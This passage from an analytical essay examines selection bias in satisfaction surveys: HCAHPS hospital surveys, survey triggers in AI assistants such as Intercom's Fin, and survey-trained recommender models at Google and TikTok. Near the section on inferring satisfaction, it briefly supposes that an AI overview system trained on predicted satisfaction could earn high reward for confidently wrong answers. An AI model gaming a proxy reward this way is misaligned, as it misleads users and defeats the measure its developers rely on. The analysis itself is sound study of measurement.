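The vendor also separates patients' answers from their names. Staff who provide care must not be able to identify the patients who responded, and telephone interviewers shouldn't know the patients personally. A patient who gives a low rating therefore has less reason to fear an awkward conversation than Wille did at the car dealership. Hospitals are also not allowed to ask patients to explain a particular answer.

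The hospital still chooses and pays the vendor, so the vendor has a financial reason to keep the hospital happy. CMS addresses this with site visits, reviews of survey materials and checks on the submitted data. If a vendor breaks the rules, CMS can withdraw the vendor's approval and withhold publication of its clients' results, which can reduce those hospitals' Medicare payments.

### What hospitals may say

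Even with random sampling, a nurse could ask patients for a 10, so CMS regulates what hospitals say about the survey. Hospitals may tell patients that a questionnaire might arrive and encourage them to complete it, but they may not offer a reward for answering, show patients the questionnaire in advance or suggest that they want a particular answer. According to CMS's draft guidelines, staff also can't wear buttons that display "Always" or "10", two of the most favourable answers on the questionnaire.

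The restrictions also cover wording that resembles the survey's. A nurse may ask "Are the nurses answering your questions?" but not "Did the nurses always answer your questions?" Hospitals can't claim on posters that doctors and nurses always listen carefully to patients. CMS wants to prevent hospitals from suggesting the favourable answer to patients before they see the question.

Because hospitals may encourage patients to take part, staff could raise the score by choosing whom to encourage. Suppose that 72% of a hospital's patients would give it a top rating, and that the response rate is 23% among both these patients and the rest. If nurses encouraged only the patients who would give a top rating, and raised that group's response rate to 26%, the measured score would rise to about 74%. This would break CMS rules, which prohibit activities meant mainly to influence which patients respond.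 But the rules are hard to enforce because the encouragement happens in private conversations and each sentence may be permissible on its own.

### Adjusting for patients and survey mode

People may answer differently on paper than to an interviewer, and a telephone survey may reach people who ignore mail. A hospital could exploit this by choosing the survey mode that produces the highest scores. Hospitals also treat different kinds of patients, and some may rate the same care higher than others do. CMS adjusts the results for survey mode and patient mix before publishing them. CMS's *Mode & Patient-Mix Adj* page notes that the patient-mix adjustment now includes self-rated mental health.

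CMS has run several experiments to estimate the effects of survey mode. CMS's *What's New* (2026) describes one that covered patients discharged from more than 40 randomly selected hospitals between April and September 2021. Within each hospital, CMS randomly assigned sampled patients to one of six ways of receiving the survey. In a simplified case, if 75% of the telephone group and 72% of the mail group gave top ratings, CMS could subtract 3 points from the scores of hospitals that use the telephone. Because the assignment was random, the difference would reflect the mode's effect on both who answers and what they report.

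The adjustment for patient mix is less secure because it can use only the characteristics that CMS records. It can't correct for nonresponse that depends on what patients would have said, such as when badly treated patients ignore the survey.

### The changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 experiment also tested surveys that begin by email. CMS introduced three versions of these for patients discharged from January 2025 onwards. They use mail, telephone or both to follow up with people who don't respond to the email. In the second quarter of 2024, about 85% of hospitals used mail alone, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2025). A year later that had fallen to 44%, and 46% used a version that starts with email.

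Other changes affect who can respond. Hospitals must now give the Spanish questionnaire to patients who prefer Spanish, and another person may answer for a patient who is unable to. CMS extended data collection from 42 to 49 days and ended automated telephone surveys. These changes should bring in some patients the old survey missed, but they also make trends harder to interpret, because a hospital's score may change when different patients answer.

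CMS also limited hospitals to 12 questions of their own, placed after the official ones. Previously there was no limit, so a hospital could add enough questions to discourage people from responding.

CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) made smaller changes, starting with July 2026 discharges. Vendors that email surveys must now send test surveys to their own project staff at least once a quarter to check that the surveys arrive. Random sampling and the 42-day window remain the same.

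### Patients who don't answer

CMS's *Summary of HCAHPS Survey Results* (2026) reports a national response rate of 23% for patients discharged between October 2024 and September 2025, ranging from 16% in Washington, DC, to 34% in North Dakota. More than three-quarters of the sampled patients did not respond, but the rate isn't bad for a satisfaction survey. The Los Angeles Times reports that companies consider anything above 25% a great success.

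On average, 72% of those who answered gave their hospital a 9 or 10. If we treat the country as one large sample and assume nothing about the patients who didn't answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 94%. The extremes are implausible, but if satisfied patients were only about a third more likely to respond than others, a true score of 66% would appear as 72%.

States with high response rates often have high scores. In North Dakota 76% of respondents gave a top rating, compared with 64% in Washington, DC. But Louisiana also reached 76%, with a response rate of 21%. Better hospitals might lead more patients to respond, or regional habits might affect both whether patients respond and how they rate their hospital.

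Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates*, tested experimentally whether response rates affect scores. In earlier observational studies, the two were positively related between hospitals but negatively related between patients. The researchers randomly assigned patients within each hospital to a 59-question or a 32-question survey. The longer survey reduced the response rate, but the reduction did not affect HCAHPS scores.

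Defenders of the survey can cite this as good evidence that a hospital isn't penalised just because fewer of its patients respond. It also suggests that attaching extra questions is a poor way to manipulate the score. But the comparison covers only people who responded, so it can't show what patients who ignore both versions think. The people deterred by 27 more questions may have ordinary opinions, while those who would never answer may include many who were too ill or too angry.

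### Does delay change the answers?

Under HCAHPS, a patient contacted two days after discharge may answer that week, while one contacted on day 42 could answer as late as day 91. It isn't obvious which patient would answer more favourably. Someone who has just got home may be relieved and grateful, or still in pain. Three months later, minor irritations may have faded, but a complication may have made the patient doubt the treatment.

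Late answers may be less favourable because of the delay or because different people give them, and comparing them with early answers doesn't show which. Many late answers come from patients who needed a reminder. Others come from patients with no email address, who had to wait for a letter. In the email-and-mail version, that letter goes out eight days after the first invitation.

The 2021 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay either. CMS varied how long patients had to answer online (6, 8 or 10 days) before another method began. But it randomly assigned people to ways of receiving the survey, which differ in much more than timing.

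A direct test would randomly assign patients to be first contacted after, say, one week or five weeks, and keep everything else the same. With 10,000 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, small enough to detect a 2-point effect. HCAHPS collects that many answers in a little over three days.

Hospitals and their vendors can choose when to contact patients within the window. If early answers were more favourable, a hospital could contact all its patients on the third day. Its sample would still be random, but it could gain an advantage over a hospital that waited a month, unless CMS's adjustments removed that advantage.

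### Payment and the quality of care

Even an accurate satisfaction survey could encourage bad care if hospitals earn money by pleasing patients. In the best-known dispute, some doctors argued that HCAHPS's former questions about pain management pushed hospitals to prescribe opioids too freely. A patient who received unnecessary opioids might be truly satisfied, so both true and measured satisfaction could rise while care got worse, even with random sampling and an independent vendor.

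In January 2018, CMS replaced the questions with ones about how well staff communicated about pain, and it removed those too for patients discharged from October 2019. CMS's timeline records these changes, but they don't show whether the original questions had affected prescribing, because an agency might remove a question either because it caused harm or to end a damaging controversy. A fall in prescriptions afterwards wouldn't show this either, because US opioid prescribing was already falling.

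CMS argues that publishing the scores gives hospitals a reason to improve and makes them more accountable. That is plausible for questions about cleanliness or whether nurses explain things clearly, because patients' opinions on these are close to what the hospital should be improving. Patients are less able to judge whether they needed a particular drug. The case for tying payment to satisfaction therefore varies by question, and it is unclear how much the remaining questions distort care.

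Hospitals can also create the same incentives as the car dealership by using HCAHPS scores to reward individual wards or employees. CMS strongly discourages using the scores to judge individual staff, since the questions are about nurses and doctors in general, and it warns that comparisons between wards are unreliable without large samples. If a hospital's 300 answers came equally from ten wards, each ward's score would have a standard error of about 8 points. Much of the difference between a rewarded ward and an unrewarded one could be luck, but the nurses in both would have a personal reason to influence their patients' answers.

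## Assistants and phones that question people during use

Makers of voice assistants and chatbots often survey people during use, so these surveys miss anyone who has stopped using the product. A hospital, by contrast, can survey patients from a list of everyone it discharged, including those who would never choose to come back.

### Surveying only the users who stay

Xiu and colleagues model this with two consecutive periods, such as two months. In the first, N people use the assistant and a share s of them are satisfied. A satisfied person uses it again in the second period with probability p, and a dissatisfied person with the lower probability p − Δp. Another N′ people, who were inactive in the first period, use it in the second, and the model assumes that the same share s of them are satisfied.

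A survey of everyone active in the second period therefore reaches spN + sN′ satisfied people and (1 − s)(p − Δp)N + (1 − s)N′ dissatisfied ones. Dividing the satisfied people by the total and subtracting s gives

error = s(1 − s)Δp / (p + N′/N − (1 − s)Δp).

This is a special case of the covariance formula. The numerator is the covariance between being satisfied and being available to survey, and the denominator is the number of active users in the second period divided by the number in the first.

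Xiu and colleagues simplify the formula by assuming that pN + N′ is about N, so p + N′/N is about 1. In their example, s is 0.6 and Δp is 0.3. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072 and the denominator is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, so the error is about 0.08 and satisfaction measured by the survey is 68% instead of 60%.

With 1,000 users and p = 0.9, for example, 540 of the 600 satisfied users return, but only 240 of the 400 dissatisfied ones. If 100 other people join them, 60 of whom are satisfied, then 600 of the 880 people surveyed are satisfied, or 68%. The simplification is slightly inconsistent, because it is meant for a product with a stable number of users, and this one has lost 120. The inconsistency hardly matters, because the survey result would be 67% if 220 people joined instead, keeping the total at 1,000.

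The bias can also build up. If nobody joined and the same return rates applied every month, the survey score would be 69% after one month, 77% after two and 84% after three, even if the product never changed. A product's score could even rise if it annoyed dissatisfied users into leaving faster. If Δp rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the simplified formula would give 75%.

### How strongly a bad answer keeps people away

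The value of 0.3 for Δp is hypothetical, but Xiu and colleagues also measured how people behaved after a bad answer. They sampled one interaction from each of about 14,000 US smartphone users who had used the assistant during two weeks in August 2021. Human reviewers judged whether the assistant's response had been helpful, and the researchers then looked at how soon each person used the assistant again.

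Users didn't receive unhelpful responses at random, and people who make difficult requests may use an assistant more or less often than others. The researchers therefore weighted the users so that the two groups were similar in device, type of request, previous activity and time of day. Unrecorded differences, such as users' patience, could still bias the comparison.

People who got an unhelpful response were less likely to return. The gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours, was statistically significant from 8 to 65 hours after the interaction, and was no longer significant after about a week. These people were also active on fewer of the next three days, but the evidence for a difference over 14 days was weaker.

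A gap of 3.2 points is about a tenth of the one in the 68% example. With Δp = 0.032, a true score of 60% would appear as 60.8%. The two gaps aren't quite comparable, because the 3.2-point gap follows a single bad response, while the example compares people who are satisfied overall with people who aren't. Someone whose requests fail every day may be much more likely to leave. The study doesn't measure the gap between satisfied and dissatisfied users, so the 68% illustrates how large the bias could be and isn't an estimate for Apple's assistant. The timing also suggests that a single failure would affect a survey of the next day's users more than a survey of the next month's.

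Xiu and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in a second sample, which covered 5,000 people over six months. They scored the wording of each request by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a sentence is to a language model. If the model assigns probability P to a sentence of n words, the sentence's perplexity is P^(−1/n). "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scores 20.4.

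Requests from new users who soon stopped using the assistant had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for requests from those who stayed. In the August sample, the assistant gave unhelpful responses to about 20% of high-perplexity requests and 7% of the others. So the people who left were making the kinds of requests the assistant handled badly. These failures may have driven them away, but some may simply have lost interest in a new feature.

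Users who stayed may have changed what they asked for. New users' average perplexity started 30% above that of existing users and gradually fell to the same level. Xiu and colleagues attribute the fall to some people leaving and others learning which requests work. Someone who stops asking about snow depth because the answer is always wrong will appear in the logs as a person whose weather requests succeed.

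The August data show how this could affect a score. The paper's supplement reports 1,147 unhelpful responses out of 13,984, or 8.2%, although the main text gives a figure nearer 20%. If users gave up on all high-perplexity requests, the 8.2% would fall to 6.7% even though the assistant hadn't improved. Better survey timing can't correct this, because the sessions that would have gone badly no longer take place.

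To account for users who leave, Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from a fuller list than just the users active in a given period, or estimating the error and subtracting it. They also suggest sampling separately by how often people use the product and how unusual their requests are. A fuller list helps only if the company can reach people outside the product, for example by email, because a question shown inside the assistant misses everyone who no longer opens it.

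### When a phone's sensors trigger the question

Among people who keep using a device, the timing of a question can also affect their answers. Psychologists have studied this through *experience sampling*, in which participants answer short questionnaires about their mood or activity during the day. A phone can show the questionnaires at random times or when a sensor detects something, such as movement or the end of a call.

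Lathia, Rachuri and colleagues (2013) tested in *Contextual Dissonance* whether the choice of trigger matters. They collected data from 22 volunteers, mostly in the UK, who used their own Android phones for up to a month in 2012. The phones recorded sensor data throughout the day, so the researchers could compare the moments when a trigger would fire with all the moments when it could have fired.

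Between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., the phones detected sound in 38% of all 15-minute periods, but in 95% of those with movement. People used their phones in 23% of all periods and in 65% of those with movement. A researcher who sent questions only when people moved would therefore greatly overestimate how noisy their days were and how much they used their phones. This part of the study involves no questionnaires, so it separates the effect of the rule for when to ask from any effect of who answers.

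The volunteers also rated how positive and how negative they had felt "in the last few moments". The app used a different trigger each week, and the researchers randomly split the volunteers into two groups that got the triggers in different orders. Two triggers turned on the microphone at random moments. One sent a question as soon as it detected sound, and the other waited until the sound had stopped. If the microphone picked up no sound for an hour, the app sent the question anyway. Another trigger sent a question after a phone call or an incoming text, and the last sometimes sent one when the screen had been on for 30 to 90 seconds.

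| Trigger | People prompted | Answers | Average positive rating | Average negative rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as there was sound | 13 | 127 | 3.25 | 1.73 |
| Once the sound had stopped | 15 | 116 | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| After a call or text | 18 | 78 | 3.40 | 2.05 |
| While the screen was on | 14 | 85 | 3.69 | 1.39 |

People reported the most negative feelings after calls and texts. The differences from the screen trigger (p = 0.003) and from the trigger that waited for silence (p = 0.001) were the clearest in the study. Lathia and colleagues counted any result with p ≤ 0.1 as significant, which is lenient for twelve comparisons, but these two differences would remain significant after a strict correction.

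The evidence is still weaker than it looks from the p-values, because the tests treated the 406 answers as independent. The answers came from at most 22 people, some of whom answered far more often than others. Volunteers also dropped out, so each trigger reached a somewhat different group, and one person having a bad month could noticeably shift an average. Some other comparisons of experience-sampling schedules have found no differences in reported feelings.

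The experiment also cannot show which trigger came closest to people's average mood, because none of the four asked purely at random times. Calls may put people in a worse mood, which would make asking after them selective. Alternatively, a question straight after a call may irritate people, which would mean that the question had changed the answer.

The two microphone triggers provide a small test of whether asking at a more convenient moment changes the answers. They differed only in whether the phone waited for silence before asking, which might avoid interrupting a conversation. Positive ratings were higher when the phone waited (p = 0.059, or 0.03 in a one-sided test). Lathia and colleagues suggest that people may have found the immediate questions more intrusive.

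It is less clear whether waiting made people more willing to answer. The average person's response rate rose slightly, from 68% to 73%, but the share of all questions answered fell from 92% to 81%. People also took an average of 57 minutes to respond, up from 21, so many answers about "the last few moments" described a time well after the trigger had sent the question.

### How current assistants decide when to ask

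Some makers of AI assistants publish the rules for their satisfaction surveys. Kapa, whose assistant answers questions on its customers' websites, has one of the simplest sets. According to Kapa's *User satisfaction*, each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey with a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who receives the survey can't get another for 30 days, a delay called a *cool-off period*.

This rule doesn't depend on how good the answer was, so the assistant can't raise its score by choosing favourable moments. An analyst who knows when each person last received a survey can also work out whether a question had a 4% chance of triggering one or no chance. But a score meant to represent users rather than questions would over-represent frequent users, since someone who asks ten questions has a 34% chance of seeing the survey and someone who gives up after one has a 4% chance.

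Anthropic publishes part of the rule for Claude Code, its programming assistant. *Data usage* explains that users may see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" and can dismiss it. Anthropic records dismissals as well as ratings, so it knows something about people who saw the question and chose not to rate the session. It doesn't train its models on the responses, so a model can't learn from this survey to seek good ratings, but people could still use the score to choose between versions.

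Users can set the probability of the survey from 0 to 1, or turn it off. *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's settings documentation, describes this as the probability that the survey appears "when eligible". It mentions a default rate but doesn't give the number. Neither document explains what makes a session eligible, and the eligibility rule could matter more than the rate. If a session had to last ten minutes, the survey would miss people who gave up after five, even if it sampled the rest at random.

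Fin, a customer-service agent made by the software company Intercom, has a rule that depends much more on how the conversation goes. Intercom's programming guide *Submit a CSAT rating* (CSAT stands for customer satisfaction) states that Fin determines when to request a rating, using settings chosen by the business that deploys it.

In April 2025, the help pages for Fin said that it could survey customers when they clicked a button labelled "That helped" or became inactive. By January 2026, a positive reply had replaced the button click, and Fin could also survey customers who needed a member of staff. According to a June 2026 version of the instructions, businesses can choose to send surveys after a positive message such as "Yes, that helped", after inactivity, or after both. When a customer replies positively, Fin waits 30 seconds in case they have another question.

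A business that chooses only the positive-message option comes close to review gating, because it surveys people who have just indicated that they are happy, though some dissatisfied customers also write "Ok, thanks" out of politeness. Suppose that 660 of 1,000 customers are satisfied, of whom 396 thank the agent and 264 go silent. Of the 340 dissatisfied customers, 34 thank the agent politely, 136 go silent and 170 ask for a person. The table shows the results if everyone who receives a survey answers it.

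| When the survey appears | Satisfied customers surveyed | Dissatisfied customers surveyed | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive message | 396 | 34 | 92% |
| After a positive message or inactivity | 660 | 170 | 80% |
| After a positive message, inactivity or a request for a person | 660 | 340 | 66% |

Customers who go silent may have already closed the window. If half of those who said thanks answered the survey but only a tenth of the silent ones did, the 80% would rise to 88%. Adding a trigger therefore helps less if the people it reaches rarely respond.

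Waiting until a conversation seems to be over avoids interrupting people or asking them to rate answers they haven't tried yet. If the customer asks something else and then sends another positive message, Fin shows the survey again so that the customer can change the rating. But an angry message or a request to talk to a person can mark the end of the agent's part in the conversation, just as thanks can.

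Businesses can build a less selective rule themselves. In *Automated CSAT Follow-Up for Fin*, an Intercom support engineer tells a customer that a rating request can go on any path in the workflow, including straight after Fin's response. Two companies' Fin scores may therefore not be comparable, because one may have surveyed everybody and the other only people who said thank you. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whom each company surveyed.

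Intercom's *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT* describes a separate survey that can appear after a human agent takes over from the AI agent. A customer still angry about the AI agent's answers may give the human agent a low rating, just as callers angry with AT&T gave low ratings to call-centre staff.

### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

A company can estimate satisfaction from what people do instead of asking most of them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, apply this approach to AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above ordinary results. The estimate uses the search query, the overview, how long the person looked at it, which results they clicked, and whether they searched again.

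These signals are ambiguous. A person who opens a web page and reads it for more than 30 seconds may have found the overview inadequate, or the overview may have made them curious about something else. Wang and colleagues therefore use a language model to interpret each action in context and label it as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, or as neutral. The model then combines these interpretations into a predicted rating from 1 to 5.

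The researchers trained the model on ratings from a pop-up questionnaire in a commercial search engine. The full dataset has 6,589 rated searches by about 5,400 people. The model received a reward for predicting the user's rating accurately and a larger one for interpreting important actions the way a more capable language model did. The ratings also influenced this second reward, because the researchers kept the capable model's interpretations only when those interpretations led to the rating the user had given.

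On 1,318 searches set aside for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings and were wrong by an average of 1.08 points. The strongest of the older behaviour-based methods reached a correlation of 0.41. Behaviour clearly adds information, since removing it from a version without this training lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. But a correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, so they are a poor guide to any one person's satisfaction.

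An average over many searches could still be accurate if the individual errors cancelled out. Whether they did depends on who answered the pop-up, and the paper doesn't report how the search engine decided when to show it or what share of people responded.

In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, surveying mostly after good ones raised the score from 66% to 84%. This approach can remove that error if the model can tell good sessions from bad ones. It then estimates that 90% of users are satisfied after good sessions and 30% after bad ones. Applying those rates to all 600 good sessions and 400 bad ones gives the true score of 66%.

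If satisfied users are also twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, the plain average rises to 91%. From these answers, the model estimates satisfaction rates of 95% and 46% for the two kinds of session, and 75% for all sessions. Like weighting by the probability of asking, the model does not correct the error from selective answering, because satisfied people are still overrepresented in the answers from each kind of session.

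The covariance formula applies here within each group of sessions that look the same to the model. If X stands for everything the model observes about a session, the error in an otherwise perfect model's average is

error = E[Cov(Y, p | X) / E[p | X]],

where the bar means "among sessions with the same X". The error is zero if, among sessions with the same observed behaviour, satisfaction is unrelated to the chance of getting an answer. Richer behavioural data make this more plausible. They can't guarantee it, because two people may behave identically and differ only in how annoyed they are.

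The model, like weighting, needs some answers from every kind of session. If a customer-service agent surveys only people who say thank you, a model trained on those surveys has to use their answers to estimate how satisfied people who demand a refund are.

Testing the model on more pop-up ratings doesn't reveal these errors, since the test data have the same bias as the training data. Wang and colleagues also ran a laboratory study in which 31 participants made 554 searches and rated the overview after each one, so nobody could rate only the good ones. That dataset was too small for training, and the researchers evaluated only an untrained version of their method on it. Applying the model trained on pop-ups to these searches would have been a useful check, though an imperfect one because the participants were working on assigned tasks.

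Human reviewers are another alternative. In the study of Apple's assistant, they judged interactions whether or not the user was willing to answer a survey, which avoids selective answering. But reviewing is expensive, and a reviewer may consider a response helpful when the user didn't. Neither a reviewer nor a predictive model can assess sessions that never happened because someone stopped using the product.

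Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a direct reward for training AI overview systems, but they haven't tried it. This would make prediction errors matter more, because training would favour overviews that produce the behaviour the model associates with satisfaction. For example, if a second search lowered predicted satisfaction, an overview could receive a high reward for a wrong answer stated so confidently that people stopped searching.

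## Google and TikTok: satisfaction models trained on the few who answer

A recommender system chooses which few videos or articles, out of millions, to show someone next. For years these systems ranked items mainly by engagement, such as clicks and watch time. Several platforms now also survey people about individual items, train a model on the answers, and rank partly by the satisfaction it predicts. Errors in the survey data therefore affect what people watch as well as what managers read in reports.

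### From a few answers to a ranking

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a satisfaction model trained on survey responses in a large, unnamed Google recommender. The system shows surveys uniformly to all users and asks each person to rate one item from their recent history. People answer about 2% of these surveys, but the platform needs a satisfaction estimate for every item it might show to every user.

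The satisfaction model predicts the survey answers that users haven't given. It is a neural network whose inputs describe the user (such as recent activity, favourite topics and location), the item (topic, age and popularity) and the context (device and time of day). Training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to the answers people gave. It can then predict an answer for someone who has never answered a survey, based on similar people and items. The recommender combines this prediction with predictions of engagement and shows the items with the highest totals.

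Showing surveys uniformly across the items people have used keeps the system from selecting which items to ask about, but people still decide whether to answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with the score, whereas app developers say that unhappy users are more likely to leave unprompted reviews. An unanswered survey has no score, so this comparison must rely on averages or predictions for groups of surveys, and the paper doesn't explain which. The pattern suggests that satisfied people are more likely to answer, but doesn't prove it for individuals.

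Selective answering can put items in the wrong order. Suppose a prank video satisfies half of its viewers, and 4% of the satisfied viewers answer a survey, compared with 1% of the others. Then 80% of the answers are favourable. A cooking video satisfies 70% of its viewers, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers both answer at a rate of 2%, so 70% of its answers are favourable. A model that learns from these answers will rank the prank video higher, and the recommender will show it to more people. The order would still be correct if selective answering inflated both scores by the same amount.

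### Google's two-headed network

Christakopoulou and colleagues added a second output, or *head*, to the network. Both heads use the same internal description of the user, item and context, but each has its own later layers. One predicts the survey score and learns from answered surveys. The other predicts whether the person will answer and learns from every survey shown, which gives it about fifty times as many examples.

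The satisfaction head uses the second head's predictions for inverse propensity weighting. The network learns by minimising

total loss = Σ (error in predicted score / predicted probability of answering) + loss of the response head,

where the sum covers the answered surveys. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts four times as much as one from someone with a 4% chance.

The response head was hard to train because there were about 49 unanswered surveys for each answered one. A model could be right 98% of the time by predicting that nobody would answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore discarded most of the unanswered surveys, leaving equal numbers of each kind. The head then learned much faster and became better at distinguishing answered surveys from unanswered ones.

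A model that learns from half-and-half data greatly overestimates response rates, so the researchers converted its predictions back to the original scale. If q is the prediction from the balanced data, the standard conversion for a 2% response rate is

p = q / (q + 49(1 − q)).

The conversion turns a prediction of 50% into 2% and a prediction of 75% into 5.8%. As a result, an answer from the person with the 50% prediction counts 2.9 times as much as one from the person with the 75% prediction, instead of 1.5 times as much.

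### Clipping the weights

Very small probabilities produce very large weights, which let a handful of answers dominate training. Christakopoulou and colleagues limited, or *clipped*, the weights to the range between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates. They accepted that this leaves some bias. Schnabel and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the compromise, which is that overestimating small probabilities can help if it reduces random error more than it increases bias.

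The downside can be large. In the following example, four equal-sized groups of users each receive 10,000 surveys, and the platform clips the weights at response rates of 1% and 2.5%.

| Response rate | Users satisfied | Answers | Full weight | Clipped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 50% | 40 | 250 | 100 |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 70% | 250 | 40 | 40 |
| 4% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 40 |

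The true score is 65%. The plain average of the answers is 73%, full weighting gives 65%, and clipped weighting gives 69.5%. Clipping removes less than half of the plain average's error, mainly because it gives too little weight to people who hardly ever answer. In return, changing one answer in the first group moves the score by 0.25 points instead of 0.6.

### What the weights do inside a model

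Weighting works differently in a prediction model than in a simple average. The response head uses the same recorded features as the satisfaction head, so people and items with identical features get identical weights, which leaves their average answer unchanged. Each answer about the prank video would count 40 times and each answer about the cooking video 50 times, but 80% of the answers about the prank video would still be favourable.

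The weights matter when the model can't fit every group well. They increase the penalty for errors about people who rarely answer, so training reduces those errors first, which may make the model less accurate for people who often answer.

Google's results are broadly consistent with this. In a test on recorded survey answers, the weighted model predicted scores more accurately than the original model when the estimated chance of answering was low, and about as accurately when it was high.

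The researchers then ran a live experiment to compare recommendations from the two models. They randomly divided users' browser cookies into buckets, calculated each bucket's response rate, and sorted the buckets into six groups by that rate. They report that "unsatisfying engagement" fell significantly overall, and it fell most in the groups with low response rates. It rose slightly in the group with the highest response rates, 2.6% to 4.8%, which Christakopoulou and colleagues consider acceptable given the improvement in the other groups.

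The comparison between groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance may have produced much of the spread in response rates. Large random buckets should have nearly the same response rate, but these ranged from below 0.84% to 4.8%, so each may have included only a few hundred surveys. If so, the groups differ less in their willingness to answer than their response rates suggest. The overall fall in unsatisfying engagement doesn't depend on this grouping, but the paper doesn't define the term. If the measure comes from surveys, it omits people who don't answer them.

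### TikTok's surveys

TikTok uses surveys mainly to find videos that people don't want to see. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe two main types, both shown in the video feed. The satisfaction survey offers the answers "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The inappropriateness survey asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok. People who choose "no" or "only for 18+" see a second page that asks for a reason, such as sexually suggestive, violent or hateful content.

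The survey model has a separate head for each answer it predicts, including "I don't like it" and the reasons for finding a video unsuitable. TikTok multiplies each predicted probability by a chosen weight and adds the results to scores for other behaviour, such as likes and follows. It then shows the user the 8 to 10 videos with the highest totals. A negative weight on the "sexually suggestive" head, for example, would lower the totals of videos that the user would probably report for that reason.

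TikTok shows the surveys at random and at a low rate, and fewer than one in ten thousand video views get a survey answer. Yu and colleagues therefore train a separate model to predict who will submit an answer, and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. One of the model's most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before.

Yu and colleagues also train a "teacher" model to predict how people would have answered about videos that had no survey. It learns from real answers and from what people did after a video appeared, such as liking or reporting it. The researchers discard predictions in an uncertain middle range and use the rest, along with the real answers, to train the "student" model that ranks videos. The student can't use later behaviour as an input because it must predict before the person sees the video.

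This gives the student far more data, but the only new information about people who don't answer surveys comes from their behaviour. If the real answers lead the teacher to underestimate how often these people find videos offensive, it can pass that error to the student in millions of generated answers. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by combining the method with response weighting.

### Does TikTok's formula measure liking?

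Yu and colleagues write the probability that a user likes an item as

P(like | shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | shown),

where "shown" refers to the survey. They define "like" as choosing that answer in the survey. With this definition the formula is correct, because nobody can choose an answer without answering. But the left-hand side is then the probability that a survey comes back marked "I like it", which combines liking the video with being willing to answer.

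Suppose only 1% of people answer a survey about one video, and 80% of those who answer like it. The formula gives 0.8%. If 3% answer about another video and 50% of them like it, the formula gives 1.5%. A platform that ranked videos by this number would favour those that prompt people to fill in surveys.

The probability that a person likes the video, whether or not they answer, is

P(likes) = P(likes | answered)P(answered) + P(likes | not answered)P(not answered).

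At a 2% response rate, the second term covers the 98% of people who saw a survey but didn't answer it, and the survey provides no direct information about them.

If everyone were equally likely to answer, the average of Yu and colleagues' quantity would be the share of answers that are likes multiplied by the response rate. With 80% likes and a 2% response rate, it would be 1.6%. Yu and colleagues mistakenly say it would equal the share of likes alone.

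TikTok's method is better than this formula suggests, because the model learns from submitted answers and doesn't multiply its prediction by the chance of answering. The weights divide by that chance, which cancels the unwanted factor. The model therefore estimates what people with the same recorded features say when they answer. This estimate measures liking correctly if people with those features who don't answer feel the same way.

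### TikTok's results

Yu and colleagues first tested how well the model ranked answers. They used AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Response weighting raised the AUC for detecting "I don't like it" from 0.742 to 0.766, and the gains for the other surveys were similar or smaller.

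Among the quarter of people least likely to submit a satisfaction survey, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Some of this gain may be due to chance, because few people in this group answer and the paper doesn't report how many answers the figure is based on. For the survey on sexual content, the model's average prediction for the same quarter was 74% too low before weighting and still 46% too low afterward.

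In live tests, response weighting reduced the share of answers calling a video inappropriate by 3.53% and the share reporting sexual content by 1.44%. These appear to be relative changes, so an inappropriateness rate of 10% would fall to about 9.65%.

The researchers also calculated a corrected sexual-content rate, weighting each answer by the inverse of the person's estimated chance of submitting it. This rate fell by 3.9%, more than the uncorrected rate, and they take the larger fall as evidence that their method works. It may mean that people who rarely answer benefited more, but the same submission model supplied the weights for both the training and the corrected metric. If that model's estimates are wrong, the errors affect both the ranking and the metric used to evaluate it.

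Reports and dislikes are a more independent check, because every viewer can submit them without receiving a survey. In a separate test, the model that learned from invented answers reduced dislikes by 2.27% and reports by 1.47%. After TikTok launched a survey model based on these methods, dislikes fell by 2.57% and reports by 1.75%. Most people never report a bad video, so these measures also have a selection problem, though a different one from the survey's.

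### Causes that the platform doesn't record

Christakopoulou and colleagues draw the problem as a causal diagram in which a hidden variable, Z, affects both whether people answer and what they say. Z might be a person's mood or how much they cared about the topic. Ideally, everyone would answer, which would break the link from Z to answering. The researchers can't make everyone answer, so they use weighting instead.

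Weighting removes the link only to the extent that the recorded features capture Z. Suppose 100,000 people with identical recorded features receive a survey, and 66,000 of them are satisfied. If 2.4% of the satisfied people and 1.2% of the dissatisfied people answer, there will be 1,584 favourable answers and 408 unfavourable ones, so about 80% of the answers are favourable. The response model correctly predicts that about 2% of these people will answer, and so gives every answer the same weight of about 50. The weighted score is therefore still about 80%, although only 66% of the people are satisfied.

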